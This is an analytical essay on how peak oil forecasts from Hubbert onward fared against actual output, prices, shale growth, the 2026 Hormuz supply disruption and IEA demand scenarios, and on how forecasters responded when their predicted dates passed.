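| Energy Watch Group | 2007 | World oil in 2006, at 81 million barrels a day, falling to 58 million by 2020 | 89 million in 2020 and 101 million in 2025 |
| Sorrell and colleagues | 2009 | Conventional oil, between 2009 and 2031 | Record output in 2025 on their definition; still open |

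Hubbert was wrong about the height of the peak in world oil production as well as its date. World output in 2000 was twice the level he had forecast in 1956, while the peak in his 1969 revision was about 50% too high.

The Energy Watch Group's forecast was the easiest to test because it described the decline year by year. The group predicted that output would fall by about 2.4% a year after 2006. The pandemic cut world output by 6% in 2020, which brought it closer to the forecast, but the forecast for that year was still more than 30 million barrels a day too low. Even counting only crude oil and condensate, a light oil that comes up with gas, output was 77 million barrels a day, a third more than the group had predicted for all oil.

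Sorrell and colleagues have done best so far, partly because their range of possible peak dates spanned 22 years. They thought a peak before 2030 was likely and saw a significant risk of one before 2020. The range was wide because they tried many values for ultimate recovery and many shapes for the curve. In their model, an extra billion barrels of recoverable oil delayed the peak by only a few days, so moving it by a decade required very large differences in the total. Their definition of conventional oil excludes oil sands, but even without any of Canada's output, production reached a record 94 million barrels a day in 2025. The peak therefore did not come before 2020, but it could still come by 2031.

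The forecasters overestimated how hard it would be to maintain output. They calculated that the industry might have to replace more than two thirds of its crude oil capacity by 2030 just to stop output falling, and they called this extremely challenging at best. By 2025, the industry had replaced the capacity it lost and added more.

### The plateau in conventional crude

The strongest argument for the pessimists is that they were right about conventional oil, the kind they meant. World output of crude oil and condensate stayed between about 73 and 75 million barrels a day from 2005 to 2011, even though prices were high for most of that time. In 2018 the IEA reported that conventional crude, which excludes American shale oil and the oil sands, had peaked in 2008 at 69.5 million barrels a day and had since fallen by about 2.5 million. By that measure, Campbell and Laherrère correctly forecast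 the decade of the peak.

More recent figures partly support this argument. World output of crude and condensate rose by 4.1 million barrels a day between 2015 and 2025, according to the Energy Institute, and American output rose by 4.2 million, so the rest of the world produced about as much in 2025 as in 2015. Natural gas liquids, such as propane and ethane, made up more than half of the growth in total oil over the decade, and a barrel of them contains less energy than a barrel of crude. Smil's statement that crude output set a record in nearly every year up to 2018 uses a series that includes these liquids. The 2018 record for crude and condensate alone stood until 2025, so someone writing in 2024 could still have argued that the peak had passed.

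Flat output is weak evidence of depletion, however, because some producers were pumping less than they could. Saudi Arabia pumped 10.7 million barrels a day of crude in 2016 and 9.2 million in 2024, when it and its partners were limiting output to support the price. As they relaxed the limits in 2025, Saudi output rose by almost 6%.

Conventional crude also declined more slowly than the forecasters described. By the IEA's figures, it fell by about 0.4% a year between 2008 and 2017, roughly a sixth of the rate that the Energy Watch Group predicted for all oil. At that rate, the world would have had decades to adjust even without shale oil.

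### Countries and fields

Regional forecasters had many more completed peaks to learn from, and Brandt used them to test the bell curve. *Testing Hubbert* (2007) fitted six models to the production records of each of 139 regions, ranging from American states to whole continents. The models followed a bell curve, rose and fell in a straight line, or rose and fell exponentially. Each shape had a symmetrical version and one that could rise and fall at different rates.

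The bell curve did reasonably well among the symmetrical models, but no single shape suited every region. The assumption of symmetry held up poorly, since in the 74 regions that were clearly past their peak, output had typically grown by nearly 8% a year and then fallen by less than 3% a year. A forecaster who assumed the decline would mirror the rise would therefore usually have made it too steep, as Hubbert did for the United States. Brandt also found little sign that larger regions follow a bell curve more closely than small ones, although Hubbert had relied on irregularities cancelling out in large regions.

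A logistic curve also assumes that production peaks when half of the oil is gone, but Sorrell and colleagues report that most regions peaked well before that point. A forecaster who relies on this assumption will tend to predict a regional peak too late, even with a correct estimate of the total amount of oil. People who forecast the world peak usually predicted it too early, so their estimates of the total must have been low enough to outweigh this bias.

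A region's output can also follow a bell curve for reasons other than depletion. Deming cites Pennsylvania's anthracite coal, whose output closely followed a symmetrical curve because demand fell, with plenty of coal left in the ground. In Ohio, which Hubbert used in 1956 as a model of how a region declines, oil output peaked in about 1896 and then fell slowly for decades. In 2019 the state produced more than 27 million barrels, more than in any year of the 1890s.

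Britain and Norway are better examples of peaks that lasted. British output first peaked in the mid-1980s at about 2.7 million barrels a day, fell by roughly a third, then reached a higher peak of about 2.9 million in 1999. By 2025 it had fallen to 0.67 million. Norway peaked in 2001 at about 3.4 million barrels a day and produced 2 million in 2025. Neither country has come close to its old record, despite years of high prices and some of the best offshore engineering in the world. Norwegian output rose by 18% between 2019 and 2025, after the giant Johan Sverdrup field started up.

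Because both countries publish data for each field, forecasters could try something better than a national curve. Fiévet, Forró and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting future oil production in Norway and the UK*, extended the decline of each field separately, using the equation

f(t) = f₀ exp(−(t/τ)^β)

where f(t) is output at time t, f₀ is output at the start of the decline, τ sets how fast it falls and β sets the shape. If β is 1, output falls by the same percentage every year. If β is less than 1, the percentage shrinks as the field ages, so old fields last longer than a simple exponential would suggest. For Oseberg, a large Norwegian field, β was 0.66. The researchers adjusted each field's forecast for its average error in the past, then added oil from future discoveries by running 1,000 simulations based on the number and size of fields already found.

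They tested the method by giving it data only up to 2008 and comparing its forecasts with output over the next six years. The forecasts were 2% too low for Norway and 5% too low for Britain, while a curve fitted to each country's total output was 19% too low for Norway and 16% too low for Britain. Forecasts for single fields could be very inaccurate. For Oseberg, the method would have overestimated the remaining output by 70% in 1999 and underestimated it by 70% in 2002. But the errors were mostly unrelated from field to field, so they largely cancelled out in the national total.

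The field method was also much more stable. Adding six years of data changed its forecast of Norwegian output from 2014 to 2030 by about 10%, but increased the forecast from the national curve fivefold.

The 2014 forecast by Fiévet and colleagues is a harder test than a hindcast, because people who design a method for a hindcast already know what happened. Their paper gives remaining production up to 2030 as 188 million barrels for Norway and 98 million for Britain. These figures must be wrong, since Norway pumps 188 million barrels in about three months. They would make sense if someone added up daily rates for each month and forgot to multiply by the number of days. With that correction, the forecasts are about 5.7 billion barrels for Norway and 3 billion for Britain.

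The Energy Institute's annual figures for 2015 to 2025 add up to 6.8 billion barrels for Norway and 3.3 billion for Britain. Both countries had already passed their forecasts, with five years of the forecast period left. The Johan Sverdrup field is one reason Norway exceeded its forecast, since it was not yet producing in 2014 and the model could allow for it only through simulated discoveries. The national curves were much less accurate, forecasting about 4 billion barrels for Norway and 1.8 billion for Britain. Field data made the forecasts much better, but they still tended to be too low. Sorrell and colleagues had similarly called field-based models fairly reliable for the near and medium term in 2009.

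### Prices

The clearest test of a price forecast was a bet. In August 2005, with oil at about $65 a barrel, Simmons bet the *New York Times* columnist John Tierney $5,000 that the price would average at least $200 in 2010, in 2005 dollars. It averaged about $71 in 2005 dollars, or just under $80 before adjusting for inflation, so Tierney won.

Simmons lost by a wide margin, but he had chosen a very demanding threshold. The real price was a little higher than when he made the bet, despite the worst recession in decades, and he would have won if the threshold had been $70. The result refuted his claim that oil would triple in price, but it is much weaker evidence about whether oil was becoming scarcer.

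Other pessimists did well on price. Oil cost about $13 a barrel in 1998, when Campbell and Laherrère wrote that cheap oil was ending, and it averaged $97 in 2008 and more than $100 from 2011 to 2013. Someone who bought oil because of their article would have made a lot of money, although the world peak they predicted did not arrive.

The optimists' price forecasts were too low. In March 1999 *The Economist* suggested that oil might fall to $5 a barrel. In its 2004 outlook the IEA expected the price, in 2000 dollars, to drop back to $22 by 2006 and reach only $29 by 2030, but it averaged about $78 in 2008. Daniel Yergin, the best-known critic of peak oil, predicted in late 2004 that oil would cost $38 a year later, but it cost about $60. In 2009, after the price had crashed in the financial crisis, the energy economist Michael Lynch wrote that it would probably return to around $30. It passed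 $100 two years later.

The IEA also overestimated how much oil the world would use. In 2000 it projected 115 million barrels a day for 2020, but consumption was only about 100 million in 2019, before the pandemic. The optimists were right that output would keep growing, but the growth was slower and much more expensive than they expected.

Low prices since then have encouraged the opposite mistake. Deming calls the negative price of an oil futures contract on 20 April 2020 irrefutable evidence of abundance, but a single day's price, high or low, is poor evidence about depletion. The price went negative mostly because the pandemic had cut demand so quickly that traders had nowhere to store the oil, and by spring 2022 it was above $100 again, as Deming notes.

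### Consequences

Robert Hirsch, Roger Bezdek and Robert Wendling wrote the most careful forecast of the effects of a peak, in a 2005 report for the US Department of Energy. They listed other people's predicted dates for the peak without choosing one, and estimated how long the world would need to prepare using five remedies, including more efficient vehicles, oil sands and liquid fuel made from coal. They calculated that if governments started a crash programme only when the peak arrived, the world would be short of liquid fuel for more than 20 years. Starting ten years before the peak would still leave about a decade of shortage, while starting 20 years before might avoid one.

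This forecast is conditional on a peak, so events have tested it only indirectly, through its assumption that new supplies grow slowly. American oil output rose by about 7 million barrels a day between 2008 and 2019 without any crash programme. Most of the increase was shale oil, which was not among the report's five remedies.

The predictions of collapse failed. According to Smil, world economic output was 82% higher in 2019 than in 2005. That figure isn't adjusted for inflation, so it overstates the growth, but nothing like Ivanhoe's "economic implosion" happened. The pessimists have a respectable argument for a milder claim. The economist James Hamilton argued in 2009 that strong demand and stagnant oil production had caused the price rise of 2007–08, and that the rise helped push the United States into recession. If he was right, a few years of flat oil production were enough to do real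 economic damage, though the damage was temporary and the financial crisis did much more.

### Output in 2025 and 2026

World oil output set a record in 2025, at 100.6 million barrels a day including natural gas liquids. Crude and condensate made up 85.8 million of that, also a record.

Output then fell sharply when war between the United States, Israel and Iran cut exports through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. From March to September 2026, world supply averaged 8 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier, according to IEA figures in Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). By November, the market had lost 2.8 billion barrels, about four weeks of world production, according to an IEA estimate in Sputnik's *Global Market Lost 2.8Bln Barrels of Oil Due to Middle East Crisis* (2026).

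The 2026 drop in production happened because oil could not get out of the Gulf, whereas depletion forecasts are about how much oil the wells can produce. From the production curve alone, the drop could be mistaken for the start of the long-predicted decline, but depleted fields do not recover the way supply did once exports resumed. World supply rose by 5.3 million barrels a day between August and October, to 105.4 million. (The IEA counts biofuels and other liquids that the Energy Institute leaves out, so this figure is not comparable with the 2025 record.) The IEA expected supply to exceed demand in the last quarter of 2026 and by a wider margin in 2027.

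The crisis is somewhat better evidence about consequences. The world lost more than 7% of its oil supply within months, a much faster fall than most peak oil forecasters predicted. The American benchmark price averaged $84 a barrel in the first eight months of 2026, according to the EIA, compared with $65 in 2025. The increase was painful, but the average was far below the $200 that Simmons expected. However, governments could release emergency stocks and buyers had reason to think that the oil would come back, neither of which would help for long in a permanent decline.

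Output in October was still 2.9 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier, and Xinhua partly attributes weak demand for road fuel to electrification and more efficient vehicles. If demand never fully recovers, 2025 could be the peak year. The peak oil movement's least specific claim, that output must peak some day, would then have come true, but the forecasts that gave a date would still be wrong about the year and the cause.

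## Why did oil production depart from the curves?

Shale accounts for only about half of the oil that Hubbert's 1962 estimate missed, although it is the usual explanation for why American output rose so far above his curves. Peebles (2017), in *Development of Hubbert's Peak Oil Theory and Analysis of its Continued Validity*, a senior essay at Yale, fitted separate curves to ordinary oil and shale oil from the lower 48 states. The curve for ordinary oil gives an ultimate recovery of 219 billion barrels, 44 billion more than the 175 billion that Peebles reports as Hubbert's 1962 estimate. For shale, Peebles used a government assessment of 48 billion. Neither number is exact, but they are consistent with the production record, which was already far above Hubbert's curve before the shale boom.

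### Known fields kept growing

Estimates of how much oil a field will yield tend to rise for decades after its discovery, which geologists call reserve growth. Peebles cites a 2012 review by Sorrell and colleagues that attributes 89% of the additions to American proved reserves between 1978 and 1990 to reserve growth and the rest to new fields. Estimates for some fields were still rising 80 years after their discovery.

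Part of the growth in reserves comes from accounting. Proved reserves are a cautious figure, so the first estimate for a field is usually low, and further drilling often shows that the rock holds more oil than geologists thought. Later in a field's life, most of the growth comes from extracting a larger share of the oil. A reservoir's natural pressure typically drives out 5 to 10% of its oil, pumping in water or gas raises the total to between 15 and 40%, and newer techniques aim for about 60% (Canuto and Mazza, 2019, *Introduction to population dynamics and resource exploitation*). In a field with a billion barrels in the rock, raising the share from 30% to 40% adds 100 million barrels to reserves without a new discovery.

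A forecaster who adds up the current estimates for known fields will therefore get a total that is too low, unless he or she allows enough for future growth. Hubbert's discovery method partly avoided this problem, because he counted an upward revision as a discovery in the year companies made it. But he had to assume that the revisions would tail off along the same logistic curve as everything else.

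Some analysts have tried to correct for reserve growth by measuring how reserves grew in a sample of fields and applying the same pattern elsewhere. Peebles reports that these corrections are unreliable across a wide range of regions. They may also overestimate growth in recent discoveries, because modern seismic surveys make the first estimate of a field's reserves more accurate, so later estimates have less room to rise.

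Slow improvements in recovery mostly make the decline gentler and hardly change the date of the peak, according to earlier work by Sorrell and colleagues that Peebles cites. That matches what happened in the United States, where Hubbert's date for the peak held for decades but output fell much more slowly than he predicted.

### Price changed what was worth drilling

Oil deposits differ greatly in how much they cost to exploit, and companies work the ones that are profitable at the current price. Mercure and Salas (2012), in *On the global economic potentials and marginal costs of non-renewable resources*, describe how quickly a change in price can affect output. When oil rose past about $85 to $95 a barrel in 2007, companies rushed into the Canadian oil sands. Activity stopped in 2008 when the price fell below that level and resumed in 2009 when the price recovered. Hubbert's equation cannot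 represent such a stop and restart.

Economists have a rival theory that does include price. Harold Hotelling showed in 1931 that if the owners of a finite resource extract it at the most profitable rate, its price should rise at the rate of interest. Mercure and Salas reject this as a description of real companies, because the owners would need to know in advance where the resource is, how good it is and how much of it exists, a total that Hubbert's successors were struggling to estimate.

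High prices also reduce demand. This matters most for forecasts of a world peak, because a shortage raises the price, and the higher price shrinks the shortage by funding more drilling and leading people to use less oil. The IEA's December 2025 *Oil Market Report* projected that world demand would grow by 860,000 barrels a day in 2026. By August the agency expected it to fall by 1.6 million, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA revises down 2026 oil demand forecast*. In May demand was 5.8 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier. These figures overstate the response to price, because the closure of the Strait of Hormuz also left some buyers unable to get fuel.

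American production forecasts for the same year changed direction too. In its January outlook, the EIA (2026) expected output to stay close to the 2025 record of 13.6 million barrels a day and then fall by 2% in 2027, the first annual fall since 2021. It assumed American crude would drop from $65 a barrel to $52 in 2026 and $50 in 2027. Oil executives had said in a Federal Reserve survey that new wells in the main parts of the Permian region of Texas and New Mexico needed $61 or $62 a barrel to break even, so many would lose money at the assumed prices.

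Then the war raised the price to an average of $84 for the first eight months of the year. By September the EIA was forecasting a record 13.8 million barrels a day for 2026.

Not all of that growth was a response to price. The Gulf of Mexico accounted for about two thirds of the national increase in the first half of the year, and most of the Gulf's increase came from four large projects that had started up in 2025, before the war. But the agency had already allowed for growth in the Gulf in January. The later change was to its Permian forecast, which rose from 6.6 million barrels a day to 6.8 million.

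In that revision, a price about 60% higher than the agency had assumed added only 3% to the forecast for the Permian, where companies can respond faster than almost anywhere else. Large projects take much longer. IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* reports that world oil investment was likely to fall in 2026 for a third year running, to less than $500 billion, despite higher prices. Companies did not know how long those prices would last, and offshore rigs were scarce. An unexpected price can easily change a forecast from flat output to record output, but a large change in supply takes years of high prices.

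### Shale

Shale can hold a lot of oil, but its pores are so poorly connected that the oil barely flows. In hydraulic fracturing, a company pumps in water and sand at high pressure. The water cracks the rock and the sand props the cracks open. A vertical well passes through a shale layer within a short distance, so fracturing it releases little oil. Horizontal drilling solves this by turning the well to run along the layer for a kilometre or more, with fractures along that whole length.

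Both techniques existed before the boom. Companies had been fracturing ordinary wells since the late 1940s, before Hubbert's 1956 paper. Hubbert and later forecasters left shale out of their totals because nobody could produce its oil at a profit at the time.

Geologists had already seen new technology make an estimate of total oil obsolete. In 1919 the US Geological Survey put the country's reserves at 6.74 billion barrels, enough for 17 or 18 years. A few years later, explorers began using seismic surveys to find oil that the estimate had missed.

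The EIA's figures for tight oil, which comes from shale and similar rock, begin in 2000. By 2016 tight oil made up 51% of the oil produced in the lower 48 states, or a little over 4 million barrels a day. The Permian alone, where companies had been drilling since the 1920s, produced 6.6 million barrels a day in 2025, compared with about 5 million for the whole country in 2008. Much of the new oil was underneath or beside old fields.

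### One kind of oil, or all of it

Many peak oil forecasts covered only conventional oil, but readers took them as forecasts of the total supply. The forecasters encouraged this when they warned of shortages, which depend on the total supply because a motorist can use petrol made from shale oil as easily as any other. A peak in conventional oil causes a shortage only if other sources fail to fill the gap, and the curve provides no evidence that they will fail.

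In the lower 48 states in 2016, a perfect forecast of conventional oil production would have equaled about half of total output. Defenders of the curve can fairly judge it against conventional oil alone if the forecaster defined that category in advance. In practice, the definition depended partly on technology, since "conventional" roughly meant oil that companies already knew how to extract. If defenders can reclassify each new source as unconventional after it succeeds, no new source can ever count against the forecast.

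### Adding a second curve

Forecasters could keep the logistic curve by adding another one to it. Laherrère introduced this method, which models total production as the sum of several bell curves, each with its own size, speed and peak year. It suits places such as Illinois and France, where discoveries came in separate waves.

Adding a separate curve for shale improves the fit a great deal. Peebles compared four versions on American data up to 2016, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises each extra constant. Lower scores are better. A single symmetrical curve scored −370 and a single lopsided one −423. Two symmetrical curves, one for shale, scored −518, and making the first curve lopsided lowered the score to −628. But all four scores measure how well a curve matches years the modeller had already seen, and Peebles knew from those years that shale needed its own curve.

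A forecaster in 1995 could not have done the same, because a source has zero output before it starts producing, and a row of zeros fits any total, growth rate or peak year. The record from ordinary wells would not have helped either. The forecaster would have had to get the size and timing of the shale boom from engineers and geologists, and the curve would have added no evidence to their opinions.

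Canuto and Mazza fitted one curve to American output up to about 2005 and a second to the production since 2000 that the first did not account for, most of it shale oil. Their fit shows how much the second curve's constants matter. The peak heights in the table follow from the logistic equation.

| | First curve | Second curve |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimate recovery (billion barrels) | 230 | 46 |
| Initial growth rate per year | 5.7% | 28.5% |
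| Peak | 1976 | mid-2020 |
| Height of the peak (million barrels a day) | 9.0 | 8.9 |

The second source is only a fifth the size of the first, but it grows five times as fast, so its peak is almost as high. Hubbert argued that an extra 50 billion barrels would delay the American peak by only about five years. He was right if the extra oil came out at the same pace as the rest, which he assumed without saying so. When about that much oil arrived decades later at a different pace, it produced a second peak higher than the first.

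The second curve also failed to predict its own peak, even with nearly 20 years of data. Added together, the two curves imply that the United States would produce about 8 million barrels a day in 2025, but it produced 13.7 million. Canuto and Mazza said that only future data could confirm or contradict their prediction, but their method also pulled the date towards the present. For a starting estimate, they assumed that shale output was growing fastest in 2018, near the end of their data, which placed the peak in 2022. The computer then adjusted all the constants to fit the data more closely, and the peak moved to mid-2020. The data could not determine the ceiling, as with other S-curves fitted before they start to level off.

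### Where the curve worked

Decades after Hubbert, other researchers found a reason why discoveries might follow a logistic curve. As Mercure and Salas describe it, explorers drilling at random find oil in proportion to how much is still undiscovered. They also learn from what they have found, since new fields tend to lie near old ones. If D is the oil discovered so far and U is all there is to find, these two effects together give

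discoveries per year = kD(U − D)

where k is a constant. This is the logistic equation in another form. It holds only if U stays fixed and explorers can drill wherever they like, whatever the price.

The lower 48 states came close to meeting those conditions for most of the twentieth century. Their geology is fairly uniform compared with other oil regions, exploration had few interruptions, and records go back to 1859. Luck also helped. Peebles cites Sorrell and Speirs's explanation that early drillers had limited equipment and began in minor oil regions, and that explorers found the major ones somewhat later. Discoveries therefore rose slowly enough to mirror their later decline.

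OPEC's members meet few of these conditions. Their production does not follow a logistic curve, according to Mercure and Salas, and in 2012 their reserves equaled about 80 years of output. They chose how much to pump, so their production was a poor guide to how much oil they had. In countries where war or politics has kept explorers out, a new wave of discoveries can begin whenever access improves.

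A single region is also easier to forecast because its decline barely affects the world price. When American output fell after 1970, refiners bought more foreign oil, and Britain could do the same when its output fell after 1999. The world has nowhere to import from, so a fall in world output raises the price much more and sets off the responses that the curve leaves out. This is one reason Hubbert's success with the United States was weak evidence for a world forecast made the same way.

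Oil production in Britain and Norway has followed the predicted decline because no new source on the scale of American shale has appeared there. But it is hard to know in advance which regions will remain without one. In 2000 the lower 48 states were about the most thoroughly explored oil region on Earth, so the curve would have seemed most reliable there.

### The reply from the depletion side

People who still expect a peak soon answer that shale only delayed it, and at a high cost. Peebles argues that each new source will yield less energy per unit of energy used to extract it. Prices also support the point about cost. In the March 2026 survey, executives put the break-even price of new wells in the two main parts of the Permian at $63 and $69 a barrel. When Campbell and Laherrère announced the end of cheap oil in 1998, the market price was about $13, or roughly $26 in today's money. The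 comparison overstates their case a little because oil prices were in a slump in 1998. Still, growth in American oil production now depends on oil that would have lost money at 1998 prices.

They also argue that shale could decline quickly. A shale well loses most of its output within a few years, so companies have to keep drilling to maintain production. In January, for example, the EIA expected a drop in drilling to outweigh the gains from more productive wells. However, low oil prices would have caused that decline, rather than depletion, and the EIA changed its forecast once the price rose. Geology will presumably end the growth of shale at some point, as it does for every source, but attempts to predict when have done badly so far. Canuto and Mazza's curve peaked in 2020, and Modis's peaked in early 2021.

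### From supply peaks to demand peaks

Most of the recent argument about peak oil concerns demand. If electric cars and other substitutes spread fast enough, people will want less oil each year and output will fall with plenty still in the ground. The best-known dates for such a peak come from the IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook*, but the agency presents them as scenarios rather than forecasts of what will probably happen. Each scenario describes what would follow if governments adopted a given set of policies, without estimating how likely that is.

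*IEA*, an article for Carbon Brief (Evans and Nam, 2025), traces how the International Energy Agency's forecasts of peak oil demand changed. In 2020 the agency thought it was too soon to declare a peak. Its 2022 outlook put the peak in the mid-2030s if governments carried out their stated policies, and by 2024 the date had moved to before 2030. Most failed forecasts of a supply peak moved later as their dates approached, but this one moved earlier as governments adopted new policies and electric cars spread.

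Oil demand peaked before 2030 in all three scenarios in the IEA's 2024 World Energy Outlook. The 2025 edition brought back a scenario with no peak, which the agency had last used in 2019, as Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025) reports. The 2026 edition added a scenario in which governments respond to the Hormuz crisis by moving away from oil faster.

| Outlook | Scenario | What governments do | Oil demand in 2035 (million barrels a day) |
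|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Stated Policies | Carry out firm plans | About 100 |
| 2025 | Stated Policies | Carry out firm plans | 100 |
| 2025 | Current Policies | Add nothing to existing law | 105 |
| 2026 | Stated Policies | Carry out firm plans | Just over 101 |
| 2026 | Additional Response | Speed up electrification for security | 97 |

The 2026 figures are from The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*. By 2050, demand falls to 85 million barrels a day in the Additional Response case but reaches 113 million in the 2025 Current Policies scenario. The gap of 28 million barrels a day is about twice current US production and comes mostly from different assumptions about what governments and buyers will do.

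Critics of the agency often call these scenarios forecasts. *Return of Realism* (2026), by the American energy think tank NCEA, argues that the 2024 "forecasts" led to predictions of an early peak and left out the path the world was actually on. The criticism of the 2024 edition is fair, because readers who saw the same early peak in all three scenarios could reasonably conclude that the agency expected one. But the 2025 edition stated that none of its scenarios was a forecast, and according to BusinessDay it did not rank any of them as more likely. The Current Policies scenario isn't a forecast of business as usual either, since it assumes that governments drop plans they have already announced.

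The choice of scenarios is also political. Evans and Nam report that the agency revived the Current Policies scenario after heavy pressure from the United States, which pays 14% of the agency's budget. Fatih Birol, the agency's director, denied that this was the reason and cited growing political and economic uncertainty.

Despite the biggest oil supply shock on record, the main scenarios are not much changed from the year before, according to the Carbon Brief article *IEA* (Evans, 2026). The crisis has a much larger effect in the new cases. In one where shipping through the Strait of Hormuz remains risky, the need for oil from that route drops from 20 million barrels a day to less than 2 million by 2035, according to Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026). Samantha Gross, an energy analyst at the Brookings Institution, likewise says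 in Inside Climate News' *Global Oil Demand Falls for the First Time Since COVID* that the crisis will probably hasten a long-term fall in demand.

If output starts to fall, the price should help show whether supply or demand is the cause. Buyers bid the price up when wells cannot keep up with demand, but when demand falls, the price drops and the most expensive producers close. In the 2025 scenario where the world reaches net zero emissions by 2050, oil costs $33 a barrel in 2035 and $25 in 2050. In the Current Policies scenario, where demand keeps growing, it reaches $106 by 2050.

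A peak in demand would also leave recoverable oil in the ground for good. Hubbert had allowed for this in a 1949 paper, which Peebles quotes, where he wrote that the area under a production curve must be "equal to or less than the amount initially present". His 1956 method for dating the peak assumed that the two were equal.

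## What did peak oil forecasters do when their dates passed?

Few peak oil forecasters said a missed date had proved them wrong. Some gave a later date, others narrowed the claim to a kind of oil whose output had stopped growing, and many gradually left the subject. A handful publicly conceded and explained their mistakes, though their next forecasts sometimes failed too.

### Later dates

Colin Campbell, the founder of the Association for the Study of Peak Oil (ASPO), left the clearest series of dates.

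| Year of statement | What Campbell expected |
|---|---|
| 1998 | Crude oil peaks around 2004–05 (with Laherrère) |
| 2004 | World production peaks and starts to fall after 2008 |
| 2005 | The decline starts by 2010 |
| 2018 | "Regular conventional" oil peaked in 2005, and the peak of all oil is "imminent" |

The first entry follows *Peak oil, 20 years later* (2019) by Ugo Bardi, a chemist at the University of Florence and a member of ASPO's scientific committee. Other accounts report only that Campbell and Laherrère expected a peak before 2010. The next two entries come from smiley's *Reflection on Colin Campbell's 1999 predictions* (2004) and Resilience's *Goodbye To All That Oil*. The last comes from a letter Campbell wrote at 87, which Bardi published in *Peak Oil 20 Years Later* (2018).

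In the letter, Campbell counts oil from fracking and other difficult sources separately from regular conventional oil. If regular conventional oil did peak in 2005, the date he gave in 1998 was almost exactly right. The IEA, using its own definition, puts the conventional peak in 2008. Even the claim that a peak was "imminent" looked right for a while, because the 2018 production record for crude and condensate stood until 2025.

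Campbell also wrote that the date of the overall peak "misses the point", because the long decline afterwards is what matters. People on his side had made this argument while the dates were still years away, which suggests it was more than an excuse for missing them. *Dire Prophecy*, Resilience's press profile of Campbell, reports that a consultant who expected a peak between 2010 and 2015 agreed with him that the exact year mattered less than the fact that a peak was coming. Still, people deciding how urgently to prepare need to know roughly when the decline will start.

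Campbell blamed bad reserve figures for most of the difficulty of forecasting. He said explorers exaggerated a prospect's reserves to get managers to approve a well, and engineers then started with low estimates because they "won medals if they improved over time". He also said OPEC's members raised their figures for political reasons. Kuwait went from 64 billion barrels to 90 billion in a single year, and Campbell guessed that it had begun to include oil it had already pumped. Campbell (2009) had earlier argued that the IEA also had a motive to play down depletion, since talk of limits would strengthen OPEC's bargaining position.

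Only some of this can explain Campbell's error. He expected the peak too early, but inflated OPEC reserves would lead a forecaster to expect it too late. The engineers' low estimates could explain an early forecast, and so could his point that companies can extract more oil when prices are high.

Kenneth Deffeyes moved his date once and then kept the new one. In 2003 he was "99 per cent confident" of a peak in 2004, but he later chose Thanksgiving Day 2005. According to Chapman's *The End of Peak Oil*, Deffeyes was still arguing in 2010 that the world would never surpass its 2005 output. US government figures in Fabius Maximus' *Lessons from the hysteria about peak oil (2005-2013)*, a critical blog post, show slightly higher crude output in 2008 than in 2005, though Deffeyes may have used earlier versions of the data.

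The same post lists 22 forecasts made from 2003 to 2008, 15 of which put the peak between 2005 and 2012. By then Campbell and his old co-author Laherrère disagreed by a decade, with Campbell forecasting 2010 and Laherrère 2020.

Forecasters kept setting new dates after American shale output had begun to rise. Jeremy Leggett, who convened a British industry taskforce on peak oil, wrote in Peak Energy's *Monbiot says he was wrong on peak oil* (2012) that his group and many others expected world output to be falling by 2015 at the latest. Peak Oil Barrel's *Is Peak Oil Waiting for Godot?* gave 2017 as the latest possible year for the peak, but world output was higher in 2018.

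### Narrower claims

A forecaster could also keep the date and change what was supposed to peak. The Peak Oil Barrel blogger considered and rejected this option in *When Will Peak Oil Actually Arrive?*, which dated the conventional peak to 2005 but also counted unconventional crude because it often "works just as well".

Others played down the date. Mother Jones' *Reports of the Death of Peak Oil Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2013) said peak oil had "never been only about the exact date", but also about how long output would stay flat, how steeply it would fall, and what would happen to costs and prices. These are real questions, and the concern with price was not new, since Campbell and Laherrère had called their 1998 article "The End of Cheap Oil". But each answer is a separate forecast that can also be wrong. For example, oil cost only about $30 a barrel by early 2016, despite the predicted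 end of cheap oil.

Jeffrey Brown, a prolific commenter on oil blogs, was more concerned with exports. Suppose a country produces 2 million barrels a day, uses half and exports half. If production falls by 5% and the country uses as much as before, exports fall by 10%. Brown proposed this model around 2006, too early for it to be a response to failure. In 2013 he used it to argue that on current trends China and India would take all the world's exported oil within 17 years. That year he also expected that American output, which was recovering, would not get back to its 1985 level of 9 million barrels a day. In 2018 American output passed its 1970 record, which was higher than the 1985 level.

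The hardest version of the peak oil claim to test concerns net energy, the energy left after subtracting what it takes to find, extract and refine the oil. Heinberg still uses this argument. Yet Euan Mearns, an editor of the peak oil site The Oil Drum, wrote in 2013 that the energy return was falling but that this would probably not become a problem for many decades.

### Concessions

George Monbiot, an environmental columnist at the Guardian, made the best-known concession in *False Summit* (2012). He wrote, "In all cases we were wrong," and then listed failed dates from Hubbert, Campbell, Deffeyes and others. He argued that money had constrained supply more than geology had. Low prices before 2003 had discouraged companies from developing difficult fields, and high prices had since changed that.

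He was also unusually frank about environmentalists' motives. He wrote that they had never been sure whether they wanted the peak to happen, but that it was "a powerful lever" for influencing governments and voters who ignored the moral case against fossil fuels. When a forecast helps a cause, supporters can easily believe it for that reason rather than because of the evidence.

Monbiot relied heavily for his new view on a report by Leonardo Maugeri, an oil executive, which led him to expect world supply of about 110 million barrels a day by 2020. The world used only about 100 million in 2019, before the pandemic. His broader conclusion, that there was far too much oil for the climate rather than too little for industry, has held up much better.

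Allies disputed the concession within days. Rob Hopkins, founder of the Transition movement of local self-reliance projects, thought Monbiot had accepted an over-optimistic account. In *Peak Oil reviewed… Time for change!*, Hopkins (2012) also called for rethinking how campaigners presented peak oil. In Resilience's *Enough fossil fuels to fry us all* (2012), Bardi said Monbiot was wrong about peak oil but right about the climate.

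Mearns conceded a year later, on more technical grounds. His Oil Drum article *Three Nails in the Coffin of Peak Oil*, which grew out of a talk to petroleum geologists in Aberdeen, gives four reasons despite its title. Output had kept rising, and high prices had led companies to find tens of billions of barrels. Shale, which nobody had mentioned as a large resource when he joined the debate, had transformed American supply. Oman's output had been falling since 2000 and looked like a classic case of a country past its peak, until operators reversed the decline with better recovery methods.

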